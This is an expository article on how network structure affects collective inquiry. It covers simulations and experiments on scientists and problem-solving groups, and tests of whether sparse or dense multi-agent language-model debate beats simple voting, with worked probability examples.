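Wu compared two communities of 100 scientists with the same starting approaches and the same network. Scientists in the first always copied the best approach they could see, while those in the second copied a randomly chosen approach that was better than their own. The first community improved faster, but the second ended with better solutions in every combination of settings where scientists had at least one round of independent work between rounds of copying. When they could copy every round, this advantage became less reliable, because they had too little time to explore around each approach before moving on.

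Adding links sharply reduced the final scores of scientists who copied the best, but barely affected those who copied an approach better than their own. Copying a better approach has an advantage over random exploration, because it never requires a scientist to adopt an approach worse than her current one. But scientists are still tempted to free-ride, because in a mixed community those who copied the best did better early on and shared the good final solution that the others had made possible. Wu suggests that funding agencies could reserve some support for exploratory work.

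Every way of prolonging disagreement has risks. Zollman cites Wu and O'Connor's (2023) warning that some of these mechanisms are particularly likely to leave a community polarised. The simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) show that rational inquirers who discount good evidence take longer to reach a correct consensus. Jonard and colleagues add that improving accuracy often takes a lot of resources, so a more reliable method isn't always worth adopting.

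In most of these models, a group's diversity comes from different scientists favouring each of two theories. A newer paper, *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), simulates scientists who each hold both theories, make predictions with both, and track how well each is doing. Its example is the eighteenth-century dispute over burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning material releases a substance and gets lighter, whereas according to the oxygen theory it takes up a gas and gets heavier.

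In one test, sixteen fully connected scientists first saw materials lose mass and came to favour phlogiston. From round 80 they saw materials gain mass, and after a period of uncertainty they moved to oxygen. In another test, eight scientists measured gas uptake, for which both theories predict the same average, and eight measured mass. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

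This shows that a fully connected group can change its mind if its members remember the alternatives. It is a weaker test than Zollman's, though, because these scientists receive the same observations whichever theory they favour.

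## What have experiments with people and records of real science shown?

Most experiments on networks and problem solving test the model in Lazer and Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) rather than Zollman's. Lazer and Friedman simulated people looking for a good solution among a huge number of possibilities, while Zollman simulated scientists gathering evidence about two known options. Sparse groups did better on hard problems in both models, but for different reasons, so evidence for one model isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

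### Getting stuck on a good solution

Lazer and Friedman borrowed the *NK landscape* from biology. A solution is a string of N digits, each 0 or 1, much like the yes-or-no choices in Wu's model of research approaches. Its value is the average of N contributions, one for each digit:

V = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Each digit's contribution depends on that digit and K others, and the computer draws it at random for every combination of their values. If we picture value as height, the solutions form a landscape. When K is 0, the landscape has one peak, and a person who improves the digits one at a time always reaches it. When every digit depends on all the others, changing one digit redraws all the contributions. A solution is then a *local peak*, better than all N of its neighbours, with probability 1/(N + 1), so a problem with 15 digits has about 2,000 local peaks among its 32,768 solutions.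 Wu's scientists could also get stuck on local peaks.

In each round, every member looks at the solutions of the people she is linked to. If any are better than hers, she copies the best one. Otherwise she changes one of her own digits and keeps the change if it improves her solution.

Suppose a solution has three digits, and 111 is worth 10, 000 is worth 6, 110 is worth 5, and the other five solutions are worth 3 each. Six people sit at a round table. One holds 000, the person opposite holds 110, and the other four hold solutions worth 3. In a complete network, everyone copies 000 in the first round and the group stays there permanently, although the person with 110 was one digit away from the best solution. In a cycle, 000 takes two rounds to reach that person's neighbours, so she has two rounds to try changes of her own. If she picks a digit to change at random each round, she has a 5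 in 9 chance of finding 111, which the others will then copy from neighbour to neighbour.

The six people in this example have judged everything correctly, since 000 really is worth 6, but copying has moved them all away from the part of the landscape that contains the best solution. Larger batches of data protect Zollman's doctors, who go wrong because of misleading evidence, but would not help these six people.

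### People who search a landscape

In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) tested this kind of search with people. Participants guessed numbers, received points according to a hidden rule, and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Pérez Velilla and colleagues report that fully connected groups did best when the rule had a single peak. When the rule had several peaks, *small-world* networks, which combine mostly local links with a few long-distance ones, did better. In another of the experiments, members of a group tended to gather around the same solution even though two were equally good.

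Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, got the opposite result with a larger design. Groups of sixteen people searched a map with several local peaks for fifteen rounds. Each round, everyone picked a point at the same time, then saw their own score and the choices and scores of their three neighbours. Groups with shorter paths between members scored higher, even on complex maps, whereas Lazer and Friedman's simulation had predicted that they would do worse.

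All eight of Mason and Watts's networks had 24 links and gave each person three neighbours, so their density was always 3/15, or 0.2. Their average path length varied from 2.20 to 3.87, according to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), which repeated the task with language models. None of the networks was fully connected, although Pérez Velilla and colleagues describe the winning ones that way. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a group searches better when information spreads slowly. It doesn't test whether people do better with fewer neighbours, the feature that best predicted success in Zollman's simulations.

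The players also behaved differently from Lazer and Friedman's simulated people. Mason and Watts found that the players copied their neighbours only partially and with errors, which kept their solutions varied. Players in the networks with short paths even explored more than the others.

### How people copy

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) describes a simulation that can produce both results on the same problem. A hundred simulated people spent 200 rounds searching landscapes in which each solution was a string of 15 digits. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each combination of network and copying rule. In the main network comparison, each person looked at three of her contacts per round. Under the *best-member* rule, she considered the most valuable of their three solutions, and under the *conformity*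 rule, the most common one. Under either rule, she adopted that solution only if it was more valuable than her own. Otherwise, she tried changing one digit of her own solution.

Barkoczi and Galesic found that, on complex landscapes, networks that spread information slowly did better under the best-member rule, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, while networks that spread it quickly did better under the conformity rule, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Conformity gave better final results than copying the best member in all ten networks they tried.

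Conformity works well here because it delays the spread of a new solution until several people have found it worth keeping. Suppose a share x of a large, fully connected group holds the best solution, and the other members' solutions all differ from one another. Someone who looks at three random people and copies the best solution among them will adopt it with probability 1 − (1 − x)³. A conformist who looks at three people will adopt it only if at least two of them hold it, which has probability 3x² − 2x³.

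| Share of the group holding the solution | Chance of copying it under the best-member rule | Chance of copying it under the conformity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% |

Conformists therefore spend the early rounds searching on their own, and a fast network later helps them spread what they found. People who copy the best member already spread solutions quickly, and a slow network gives them time to search. Barkoczi and Galesic conclude that a group does badly when its network and copying rule both push it towards exploring or both push it towards copying.

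This account of the conflict is plausible, but Barkoczi and Galesic say they don't know exactly how Mason and Watts's participants decided. Their main evidence for it is that participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution when two or three neighbours held it. The conformity rule is also milder than its name suggests, since nobody accepts a worse solution to fit in. Pérez Velilla and colleagues cite a model by Fazelpour and Steel (2022) in which social pressure to agree makes a group less likely to settle on a good solution.

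If the account is right, people who copy the best solution they can see should do better in sparse groups. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested this with 180 people trained in statistics, who competed for up to $10 each to build the most accurate predictive model. One task was to forecast a company's weekly sales from any combination of 14 variables, which allows 16,384 models. Each of the eight trials compared a sparse group and a dense group that had the same problem and starting solutions. In the sparse group, people were arranged in a ring and saw the solutions of their four nearest neighbors. In the dense group, everyone was linked to everyone else but saw only the top four solutions, so both groups had the same amount to read.

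After the first round, the dense groups' average solution was 69 percent better than the sparse groups', because 64 percent of their members had immediately copied the best solution available. By the end of the fifteen rounds, the sparse group had a better average solution and a better top solution in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, one type of group would win all eight trials in only about one of every 128 experiments. Only sparse groups found the best possible solution, in four trials.

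People in the two types of group chose to explore equally often, but members of the dense groups were soon all adjusting the same model. Members of the sparse groups started from different models and examined 36 percent more distinct solutions in total. The sparse groups were ahead early enough that the fifteen-round limit probably doesn't explain Mason and Watts's result. By round 8, on average, 58 percent of people in the sparse groups had a better solution than anyone in the matching dense group.

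Brackbill and Centola's software made participants follow Lazer and Friedman's assumptions closely. Participants could change only one variable at a time, the software automatically undid any change that made the model worse, and copying replaced a participant's whole solution. The leader board also pointed everyone in a dense group to the same few models. The experiment is good evidence that dense networks harm people who search in this way, but it doesn't show how many research teams search like this.

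### Helping without copying

Scientists who talk to each other can improve each other's solutions as well as adopt them. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups of sixteen people with different skills, who could each recognise good solutions that others would miss. Those who copied adopted the best solution among their neighbours, while those who collaborated kept their own solution and asked their neighbours what improvements to it they could see.

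When people only copied, a line of people did better than a complete network, and adding links made the average result worse. The opposite was true when they only collaborated, because more contacts bring in more skills without reducing the variety of solutions. On complex problems, even the best solution in a fully connected group of copiers was worse than the best one found by the same number of people working alone. Copying did improve the average, because it gave everyone access to whatever the most successful member had found.

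Akçakır and colleagues suggest that this difference could also explain the conflict between Lazer and Friedman and Mason and Watts. Their explanation fits Mason and Watts's experiment less well than Barkoczi and Galesic's account does, because the participants had no special skills and couldn't ask each other for advice. They saw only positions and scores, although a thoughtful player could use those to guess where scores would be higher.

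The model does fit some cases from real research. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked readers of his blog to help find a new kind of proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics. Contributors ranged from schoolteachers to another winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. After six weeks and nearly 1,000 comments that everyone could read, Gowers announced that they had found one. This single success shows that people don't always need to work apart to solve a hard problem, but without a comparison group it can't show that open discussion was the best arrangement.

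### Working apart for a while

A group can limit when its members are in contact instead of how many contacts each has. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students, in groups of six, to mix ingredients into a cure for an imaginary virus. A successful mixture could become an ingredient in later ones. The most effective cures depended on two intermediate discoveries, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* In some groups, all six students could see each other's results throughout. According to *Collective minds*, a review of research on networks and group thinking, the other groups worked as three pairs that exchanged members twice.

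None of the fully connected groups reached the most complex discoveries, compared with 58 percent of the partly connected ones (ASU News, *The pitfalls of knowing more*, 2016). The difference is large, but it comes from only 24 groups. If they were split evenly between the two conditions, 58 percent is seven groups out of twelve.

Early agreement does more harm in this task than in an ordinary landscape. A group that finds A and puts all its effort into improving it may never discover B, and no improvement to A can replace B. Pairs that work separately can follow different paths, but they have to meet for anyone to combine the two discoveries. Later modelling discussed in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* accordingly suggests that an intermediate level of connection can be best.

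Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, varied only the timing of contact. Groups of three people looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Depending on the group, members saw each other's routes in every round, only in certain rounds, or never. The groups without contact often found the best possible route, but their average result was poor. The groups in constant contact had a better average but found the best route less often. The groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as the isolated groups and, like the groups in constant contact, had a high average. Their solutions improved most in rounds when members saw each other's work after a period apart.

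This is the same trade-off as in Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, where copying raised the average and lowered the maximum. Breaks largely avoided it without permanently removing any links. But groups of three are too small to test different networks, so the experiment doesn't show whether breaks would also remove the advantage of sparse links in a larger group.

### When the evidence itself can mislead

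Landscape experiments reveal little about the mechanism in Zollman's model. On Mason and Watts's map, in the statistics competition and in the search for a cure, a solution is worth the same every time someone tries it, so nobody can abandon a good one because of an unlucky result. To test Zollman's mechanism, an experiment would need uncertain results and an option that people learn about only while using it.

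Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) came closer in *Facts and Figuring*, because their groups of sixteen had to collect information as well as interpret it. In the more clustered networks, people gathered more varied information but proposed fewer different explanations. Pérez Velilla and colleagues report that the participants knew what their neighbours were doing and tried not to duplicate it. The scientists in Zollman's model never coordinate like this, so the model may exaggerate how much evidence a tightly knit group would miss, though it may be more accurate about how quickly such a group settles on one interpretation.

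In Zollman's complete network every result reaches everyone, but people in the same room don't necessarily share all their evidence. Stasser and Titus (1985) gave each student in a group different pieces of information about several candidates, then asked the group to choose the best one. The students mostly discussed what the others already knew.

Published research is a better source for studying evidence that can mislead. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results*, collected 51,292 published claims about how particular drugs affect particular genes. They compared these claims with a large programme of automated experiments that had measured many such effects in a uniform way. Claims made in a single paper agreed with the experiments 19 percent more often than chance would predict, and claims made in several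 papers agreed 45.5 percent more often.

Support from several papers was weaker evidence for a claim when the same authors contributed to many of the papers and the teams used similar methods. Among 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, Danchev and colleagues found that claims from these centralised communities replicated less often than claims from decentralised ones, which had more independent teams and more varied methods.

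Independence could matter so much because teams that share a method can make the same mistakes. Suppose each team's method wrongly supports a claim 20 percent of the time. If two teams use unrelated methods, both will make that mistake in 4 percent of cases. If they share a method and its flaws, both may make it in as many as 20 percent, and the second paper adds almost no evidence.

The study fits Bala and Goyal's argument that separate neighbourhoods protect a community from a single run of bad luck, but it doesn't show that scientists learn more by reading less. Any of these researchers could read any of the published papers, so the communities differed in who produced the evidence and how, but perhaps hardly at all in who saw it. Danchev and colleagues didn't assign scientists to communities, and they didn't look at whether anyone had dropped a good hypothesis too early. A claim that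 fails in one set of standardised experiments may also still hold in other cells or at other doses.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those fields and outsiders published considerably more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that a dominant scientist can keep rival approaches out of a field even when everyone is free to read about them. But citations measure influence, not whether the newcomers were more often right.

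## Should the same mechanism work when language models debate?

In Zollman's model, a community that agrees on the wrong drug also stops gathering the evidence that could correct it. Agreement doesn't have this effect in ordinary multi-agent debate, because the agents never run trials or look anything up. Each agent has the whole question from the start, and after the first round it receives only other agents' answers and arguments.

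This changes how a delay can help. When scientists in a cycle take longer to agree, some of them keep testing B and later share what they found, whereas models exchange opinions for a few more rounds. The extra rounds help only if the models can tell right answers from wrong ones during them, and theories of debate disagree about whether they can.

### Counting one another's answers

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models agents who can't tell which answer is right. Each agent assigns a positive number to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. If there are only two possible answers, an agent with 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one is right 60 percent of the time. The numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution of Zollman's second model to more than two options. They work like remembered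 opinions rather than the remembered results in Zollman's model.

Each agent keeps a number for each answer. After each round, it adds one to that number for every agent it saw giving that answer, including itself. Suppose five agents in a complete network all start with 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, so the correct answer's share is 60 percent. If three of them answer correctly, they all move to 6 and 4, and the share stays at 60 percent. If all five answer correctly, they move to 8 and 2, or 80 percent. If all five are wrong, they move to 3 and 7, or 30 percent.

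These ups and downs cancel on average. Let S be the total of an agent's numbers and p its belief in the right answer, meaning that answer's share of S. The agent reads n answers, including its own, from agents whose average belief is q. On average nq of those answers are right, so the agent's expected new belief is

(pS + nq) / (S + n)

If q equals p, this is p. The belief is then a martingale, like the odds against B in Zollman's model. When B is better and a scientist keeps testing it, the odds against it fall towards zero in most runs, while a few runs with very high odds keep the average constant. In the debate model, however, the average probability of a correct answer stays constant, so agents don't improve on average.

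Choi and colleagues prove that q equals p in every round if identical agents form a complete network, have no links, or form separate groups that are each complete. The equality can fail in a cycle. Suppose four agents in a cycle start with 1 and 1, and only agent 1 answers correctly in the first round. Agents 1, 2 and 4 then have a belief of 0.40, and agent 3, who saw no right answer, has 0.20. In the next round, agent 3's belief will rise on average to 0.25, because its neighbours' beliefs are higher, while those of agents 2 and 4 will fall on average to 0.375. The group's expected average stays at 0.35.

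The same cancellation occurs in any network where all agents have the same number of links and equal totals. More generally, if all agents start with the same numbers, each agent's expected accuracy stays the same after any number of rounds in any network, including a cycle, a star or a complete network. This is because the answers each agent adds are, on average over all possible debates, right with the starting probability.

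Real models roughly fit this picture. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through five rounds of fully connected debate. On a test of common-sense sentence completion, accuracy barely changed, from 79.0 to 78.7 percent. On formal logic, it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent, too large a drop to call constant. They also ran sparse debates on the logic questions, repeating each next round five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points per round. A flat average doesn't prove that the agents were only counting, though, since corrections and new errors can also cancel out.

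### What the links do change

Links can affect the group's final answer without changing each agent's expected accuracy, because they make the agents' answers more alike. In the earlier case of five independent answers to a two-option question, each right with probability 0.6, the vote is right 68.3 percent of the time.

Suppose that five agents gave these answers and then debate without favoring any answer. In every round, each agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, until all five agree. An answer that k of the five hold at the start wins with probability k/5.

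| Right answers among the first five | How often this happens | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that copying ends on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 68.3% | 60.0% |

Copying leads the group to answer correctly some questions on which only a minority of agents had the right answer, but it also leads the group to answer incorrectly a larger number of questions on which a majority had the right answer. The group is exactly as accurate as a single agent.

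If each agent is right with probability 0.4 instead, the vote is right 31.7 percent of the time and copying is right 40 percent of the time. Voting amplifies the agents' tendency to be right or wrong, so independence helps only when they are more likely to be right than wrong. Neutral debate can therefore beat the vote on questions that mislead most of the agents, even though none of them learns anything from it.

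Choi and colleagues prove that a vote among enough independent agents will almost certainly find the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other single answer. With more than two possible answers, that probability can be below one half. Their guarantee for small groups is weak. For the five agents here, it is only that the vote will be right at least 10 percent of the time.

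Agents lose their independence more slowly in a sparse network. Suppose the five agents copy for only one round, each choosing at random among its own answer and those it can read, and then vote.

| Arrangement | Vote is right if each agent is right 60% of the time | Vote is right if each agent is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| Cycle, after one round | 64.1% | 35.9% |
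| Complete network, after one round | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Either network, after full agreement | 60.0% | 40.0% |

When the agents lean towards the truth, the cycle beats the complete network, but by less than a percentage point, and having no links is better than either. When they lean the wrong way, the complete network does best, followed by the cycle and then no links.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the loss of independence as a smaller effective number of voters:

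N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always agree. After one round of copying in the complete network, any two of the five agents have a one in five chance of having copied the same answer. ρ is therefore 0.2, and the five agents are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones.

### The case for debate

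Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion, that debate improves on the first vote. Each agent considers different interpretations of the question, which Hu and colleagues call *latent concepts*, and infers which would best explain the responses it has read, so it does more than count answers.

Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20 percent and then raises it by 20 percent. One agent thinks the two changes cancel out. Another applies the second percentage to the reduced price and writes that 100 becomes 80 and then 96. That response is much more likely to come from an agent that understands percentages, so an agent that reads it should move towards the correct understanding, even if most of the group said the changes cancel out.

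The argument depends on several conditions:

- The correct understanding leads to the right answer more often than any other, and every agent gives it some chance from the start.
- The question itself is more likely under the correct understanding than under any other.
- Once the understanding is fixed, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one of the first responses fits the correct understanding better than any other.

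Hu and colleagues derive from these conditions that average accuracy rises every round and that the final answer is right more often than the first vote.

The last condition is the easiest to arrange. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, sampled ten answers to each question and kept five that were as varied as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79 to 91 percent. But selecting for variety doesn't help the agents recognise the right answer, and the five answers no longer show which answer was most common among the ten.

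The independence condition is harder to meet. The agents' first answers could plausibly be independent, but after one round all the agents have read the same text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying or shared biases would violate the condition.

Their proof also has two gaps. One is that a single good response doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises. It improves a debate compared with the same debate without it, but bad responses can still outweigh it. If every good response triples the odds in favour of the correct understanding and every bad one divides them by three, one good response and four bad ones leave the odds at a twenty-seventh of their starting value.

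The proof also assumes that the first vote is barely more accurate than the average agent and that the difference becomes negligible in large groups. For independent agents who are more likely to be right than wrong, the difference grows with group size. If each is right 60 percent of the time, a vote of five is right 68.3 percent of the time and a vote of 101 about 98 percent. If debate then raised every agent's accuracy to 65 percent and ended in full agreement, the group's answer would still be less accurate than a vote of five before the debate.

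In Hu and colleagues' experiments, with seven copies of a model per group, debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained about 4 percentage points when judging which of two responses followed an instruction better. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 8 points when judging whether statements about sport were plausible. Most of the differences were small compared with the statistical error. On one of the tests, by the second round of most debates, either all seven copies were right or none were, much as in the copying example.

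Choi and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate in most of their tests. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that both theories are right under different conditions. They say debate corrects errors when some responses carry a useful signal, and is neutral when agents only mix their opinions symmetrically. They attribute the difference to the timing and structure of the debate rather than to the agents.

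The benefit of debate also seems to depend on the models taking part. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, ran the same debate procedure with two small Qwen models. The older one, Qwen2.5-3B, gained almost nothing over the vote, while Qwen3-4B gained in every round. Choi and colleagues mostly tested models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are weak by today's standards. Stronger models are presumably better at checking an argument, so counting answers alone may describe their behavior less well.

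### What makes a debate lean towards the truth

Liu and colleagues add checking to the counting model. After reading the others, an agent examines their arguments and adds some points of its own to the answers, which Liu and colleagues call its *private critique*. Let m be the number of these points and w the weight of each answer it reads. Let δ be the number of points the right answer can expect beyond mp, its proportional share. If the condition for a martingale otherwise holds, the agent's belief in the right answer rises on average by

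δ / (S + m + wn)

Take the agent with 3 and 2 again, in a complete network of five. Suppose its critique is worth one extra vote, which goes to the right answer 80 percent of the time. Then δ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the agent's belief rises by 0.2/11, or 1.8 percentage points. In a cycle, the agent reads only three answers, including its own, so its belief rises by 0.2/9, or 2.2 points.

An agent that reads fewer opinions gives more weight to its own checking, and this is a reason to prefer sparse debate that holds whatever the effect on the vote. But the calculation assumes that the checking is equally good in both networks, and an agent that reads fewer arguments is less likely to come across the one that exposes its mistake.

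The improvement slows as the debate goes on, because S grows with every round and each new point counts for less. If δ stays constant and positive, the gain that Liu and colleagues can guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar text and their answers become more correlated. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve in the early rounds and then level off or get worse.

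Checking can also lead agents away from the truth, in which case δ is negative. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tested models that debated as judges of other models' work. The judges' biases grew significantly in the first round of debate and showed little sign of shrinking later.

A debate needs more checking the further behind the right answer is. In Zhao and colleagues' version of the counting model, a right answer with one supporter against four can win only if checking adds more than three votes' worth of evidence in its favour, assuming the agents had no preference beforehand. Checking can realistically add that much when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. If four agents call 91 a prime number and the fifth points out that it is 7 times 13, the others can confirm this with one multiplication. If the question is when an obscure treaty was signed, the fifth agent can offer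 a different date but little that the others could check.

Debate must also avoid overturning right answers. Zhao and colleagues split its gain over the vote into three parts: right answers that the vote missed and debate recovers, plus right answers that debate produces but nobody gave at first, minus correct votes that debate overturns. In the copying example with agents who are right 60 percent of the time, debate recovers 35 percent of the right answers that the vote missed but overturns 28 percent of the correct votes. Because the vote is usually correct, debate with that recovery rate would have to overturn fewer than 16 percent of correct votes to be more accurate than the vote.

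Confidence can help move agents toward the right answer if they are more confident when they are right. Zhu and colleagues weight each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it, a number between 0 and 1, instead of counting it as one full vote. Suppose agents are right 60 percent of the time and report a confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.5 when wrong. The right answer then receives about 71 percent of the expected confidence, so belief in it tends to rise. Zhu and colleagues prove this for identical agents in a complete network.

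Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report it more accurately and to take account of other agents' confidence. At first, the agents learned to ignore one another and just give an answer. Zhu and colleagues then added a reward for phrases such as "I agree", although an agent can use such a phrase without considering anyone's argument.

Yoa and colleagues instead measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to the pieces of its answer. Across 2,000 attempts at mathematics problems, 85.5 percent of answers were right when the least certain piece had a probability of at least 0.99, compared with 50.9 percent when that probability was below 0.50. In their system, a leader answers alone and consults helpers one at a time if this measure of its confidence is low.

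They point out that such a star-shaped network doesn't meet the condition in Choi and colleagues' theorem. That alone doesn't make the leader more accurate, because agents with equal starting beliefs have the same expected accuracy in every network. The leader can benefit if it consults helpers only on questions where they are more reliable than it is, or if the helpers contribute a real check.

Tools are the clearest way to avoid neutrality. An agent that runs a program, searches an archive or measures something can bring in evidence that no agent had at the start. The critique term in Liu and colleagues' formula could also represent this evidence, which favours the right answer because of facts about the world, regardless of how many agents currently believe that answer.

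### What a Zollman effect among models would require

Giving the agents tools would not be enough to reproduce Zollman's result. If every agent can run the same reliable calculation, sharing its output quickly does no harm. To reproduce the result, each agent's current opinion must determine what evidence it collects, and that evidence must be noisy enough to mislead it.

Suppose six coding agents are trying to find out why a program crashes intermittently, and there are two possible causes, a familiar one and a new one. Each agent picks the cause it thinks more likely, changes that part of the code and runs the program ten times. Because the crash is intermittent, even the right repair can seem useless after an unlucky batch of runs. If all six agents see that batch, they may all give up on the new cause, whereas in a cycle some would keep testing it, as the doctors did with B.

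The effect should disappear if the agents test both suspects regardless of their opinion, or if a single run is enough to settle the question. Based on Rosenstock and colleagues' results, it should also shrink if the agents run hundreds of tests before they reconsider. It would not appear if the agents shared only their verdicts on the two suspects, without the test results, and ran no tests after the first round.

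An experiment would have to give sparse and dense groups the same agents, starting opinions and number of tests, and run long enough for the slower groups to finish. It would also need a third set of groups without links, because a sparse network can beat a dense one just by keeping the votes more independent. In the copying example with agents who lean towards the truth, groups without links do best, followed by the cycle and then the complete network.

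Zollman's mechanism predicts a different order, with the cycle ahead of both the complete network and the groups without links. Isolated scientists do badly in his model because those who start out favouring A never test B and nobody can correct them. If starting credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and evidence comes in very small steps, a scientist working alone discovers that B is better only about 31 percent of the time.

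## Do language models answer better when each sees fewer of the others?

Sparse debate clearly uses less compute than full debate, but in most tests any gain in accuracy is no larger than the noise. The tests keep the agents and the task fixed and change who reads whom. Nearly all use exam-style questions, and the agents gather no new evidence while answering them, so these tests can't test Zollman's mechanism.

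### The first test of sparse debate

Li and colleagues ran most of their 2024 experiments with six agents, all copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and 100 questions per experiment. They compared four networks, in which every agent had five, four, three or two links. Most of the random variation came from the agents' first answers, so Li and colleagues generated those once and reused them in every network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one type of algebra problem from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

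| Method | MATH | GSM8K | Input text saved on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 60.0 | 80.0 | |
| Debate, density 1 | 64.0 ± 1.4 | 84.5 ± 1.5 | |
| Debate, density 4/5 | 67.5 ± 2.0 | 83.5 ± 0.5 | 14.6% |
| Debate, density 3/5 | 63.0 ± 1.8 | 86.5 ± 1.5 | 29.2% |
| Debate, density 2/5 | 66.0 ± 2.3 | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 41.5% |

Accuracy does not rise steadily as links are removed. A density of 4/5 gave the highest accuracy on MATH and the lowest on GSM8K, while 3/5 gave the lowest on MATH and the highest on GSM8K. Most of the gaps are close in size to the error bars, which presumably reflect only repeated debates on the same 100 questions. With accuracy around 65 percent, using a new sample of 100 questions would typically change each figure by about 5 points, though often in the same direction for all four networks.

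Li and colleagues made five more comparisons. One used GPT-4o on mathematics problems with pictures, and in the other four GPT-3.5 or the small model Mistral 7B judged which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Across all seven comparisons, the cycle beat the complete network six times, by at most 2 points, and tied once. The direction is consistent, but the network with a density of 3/5 did worse than the complete network in five of the seven. If fewer links helped in general, that network should have beaten the complete one too.

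The reduction in input is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. The agents in the cycle read 60 percent fewer answers, but total input fell by only 41.5 percent on MATH because each agent still had to read the question and its instructions. It fell by 50 percent or more when the agents judged chatbot replies.

To explain why sparse debate could work, Li and colleagues took three GSM8K questions and showed a single agent between two and five solutions, in different mixtures of right and wrong. Seeing more solutions helped the agent when most were right and misled it when most were wrong. The counting model from the previous section gives the same pattern. In that model, an agent that starts at 60 percent falls to 43 percent after reading two wrong answers and to 30 percent after five. By this reasoning, cutting links should help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, but three questions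 are too few to show that this accounts for the results.

Li and colleagues also found that agents in sparse networks took longer to agree, and that agents rarely changed their answers once they all agreed. They counted the longer debates as an advantage. Later experiments give little reason to think that more rounds help in themselves.

### Voting without any debate

Choi and colleagues compared full and sparse debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. They used five agents and seven sets of 100 to 300 questions each, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgments of chatbot replies. Their sparse network was a cycle, which has a density of 1/2 for five agents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven sets.

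| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Complete network, two rounds of reading | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Cycle, two rounds of reading | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Complete network, five rounds of reading | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Cycle, five rounds of reading | 71.6 | 67.5 |

The two networks never differ by much more than a point, and neither is always ahead. The vote beats both.

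These averages hide larger differences in opposite directions. On formal logic, the complete network beat the cycle by 4 to 8 points for both models, whether they debated for two, three or five rounds. On arithmetic, the cycle scored up to 14 points higher and never lower. But there were only 126 logic questions and 100 arithmetic questions, so an 8-point gap in logic is ten questions.

Arithmetic also explains why the vote did so well with Qwen. The vote got 99 percent of the sums right, compared with 76 percent for the complete network and 84 percent for the cycle after two rounds. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2 percent, the complete network 73.4 and the cycle 71.5, so debate in the complete network did not lower the average. With Llama, the vote stays more than 2 points ahead of both networks even without the sums.

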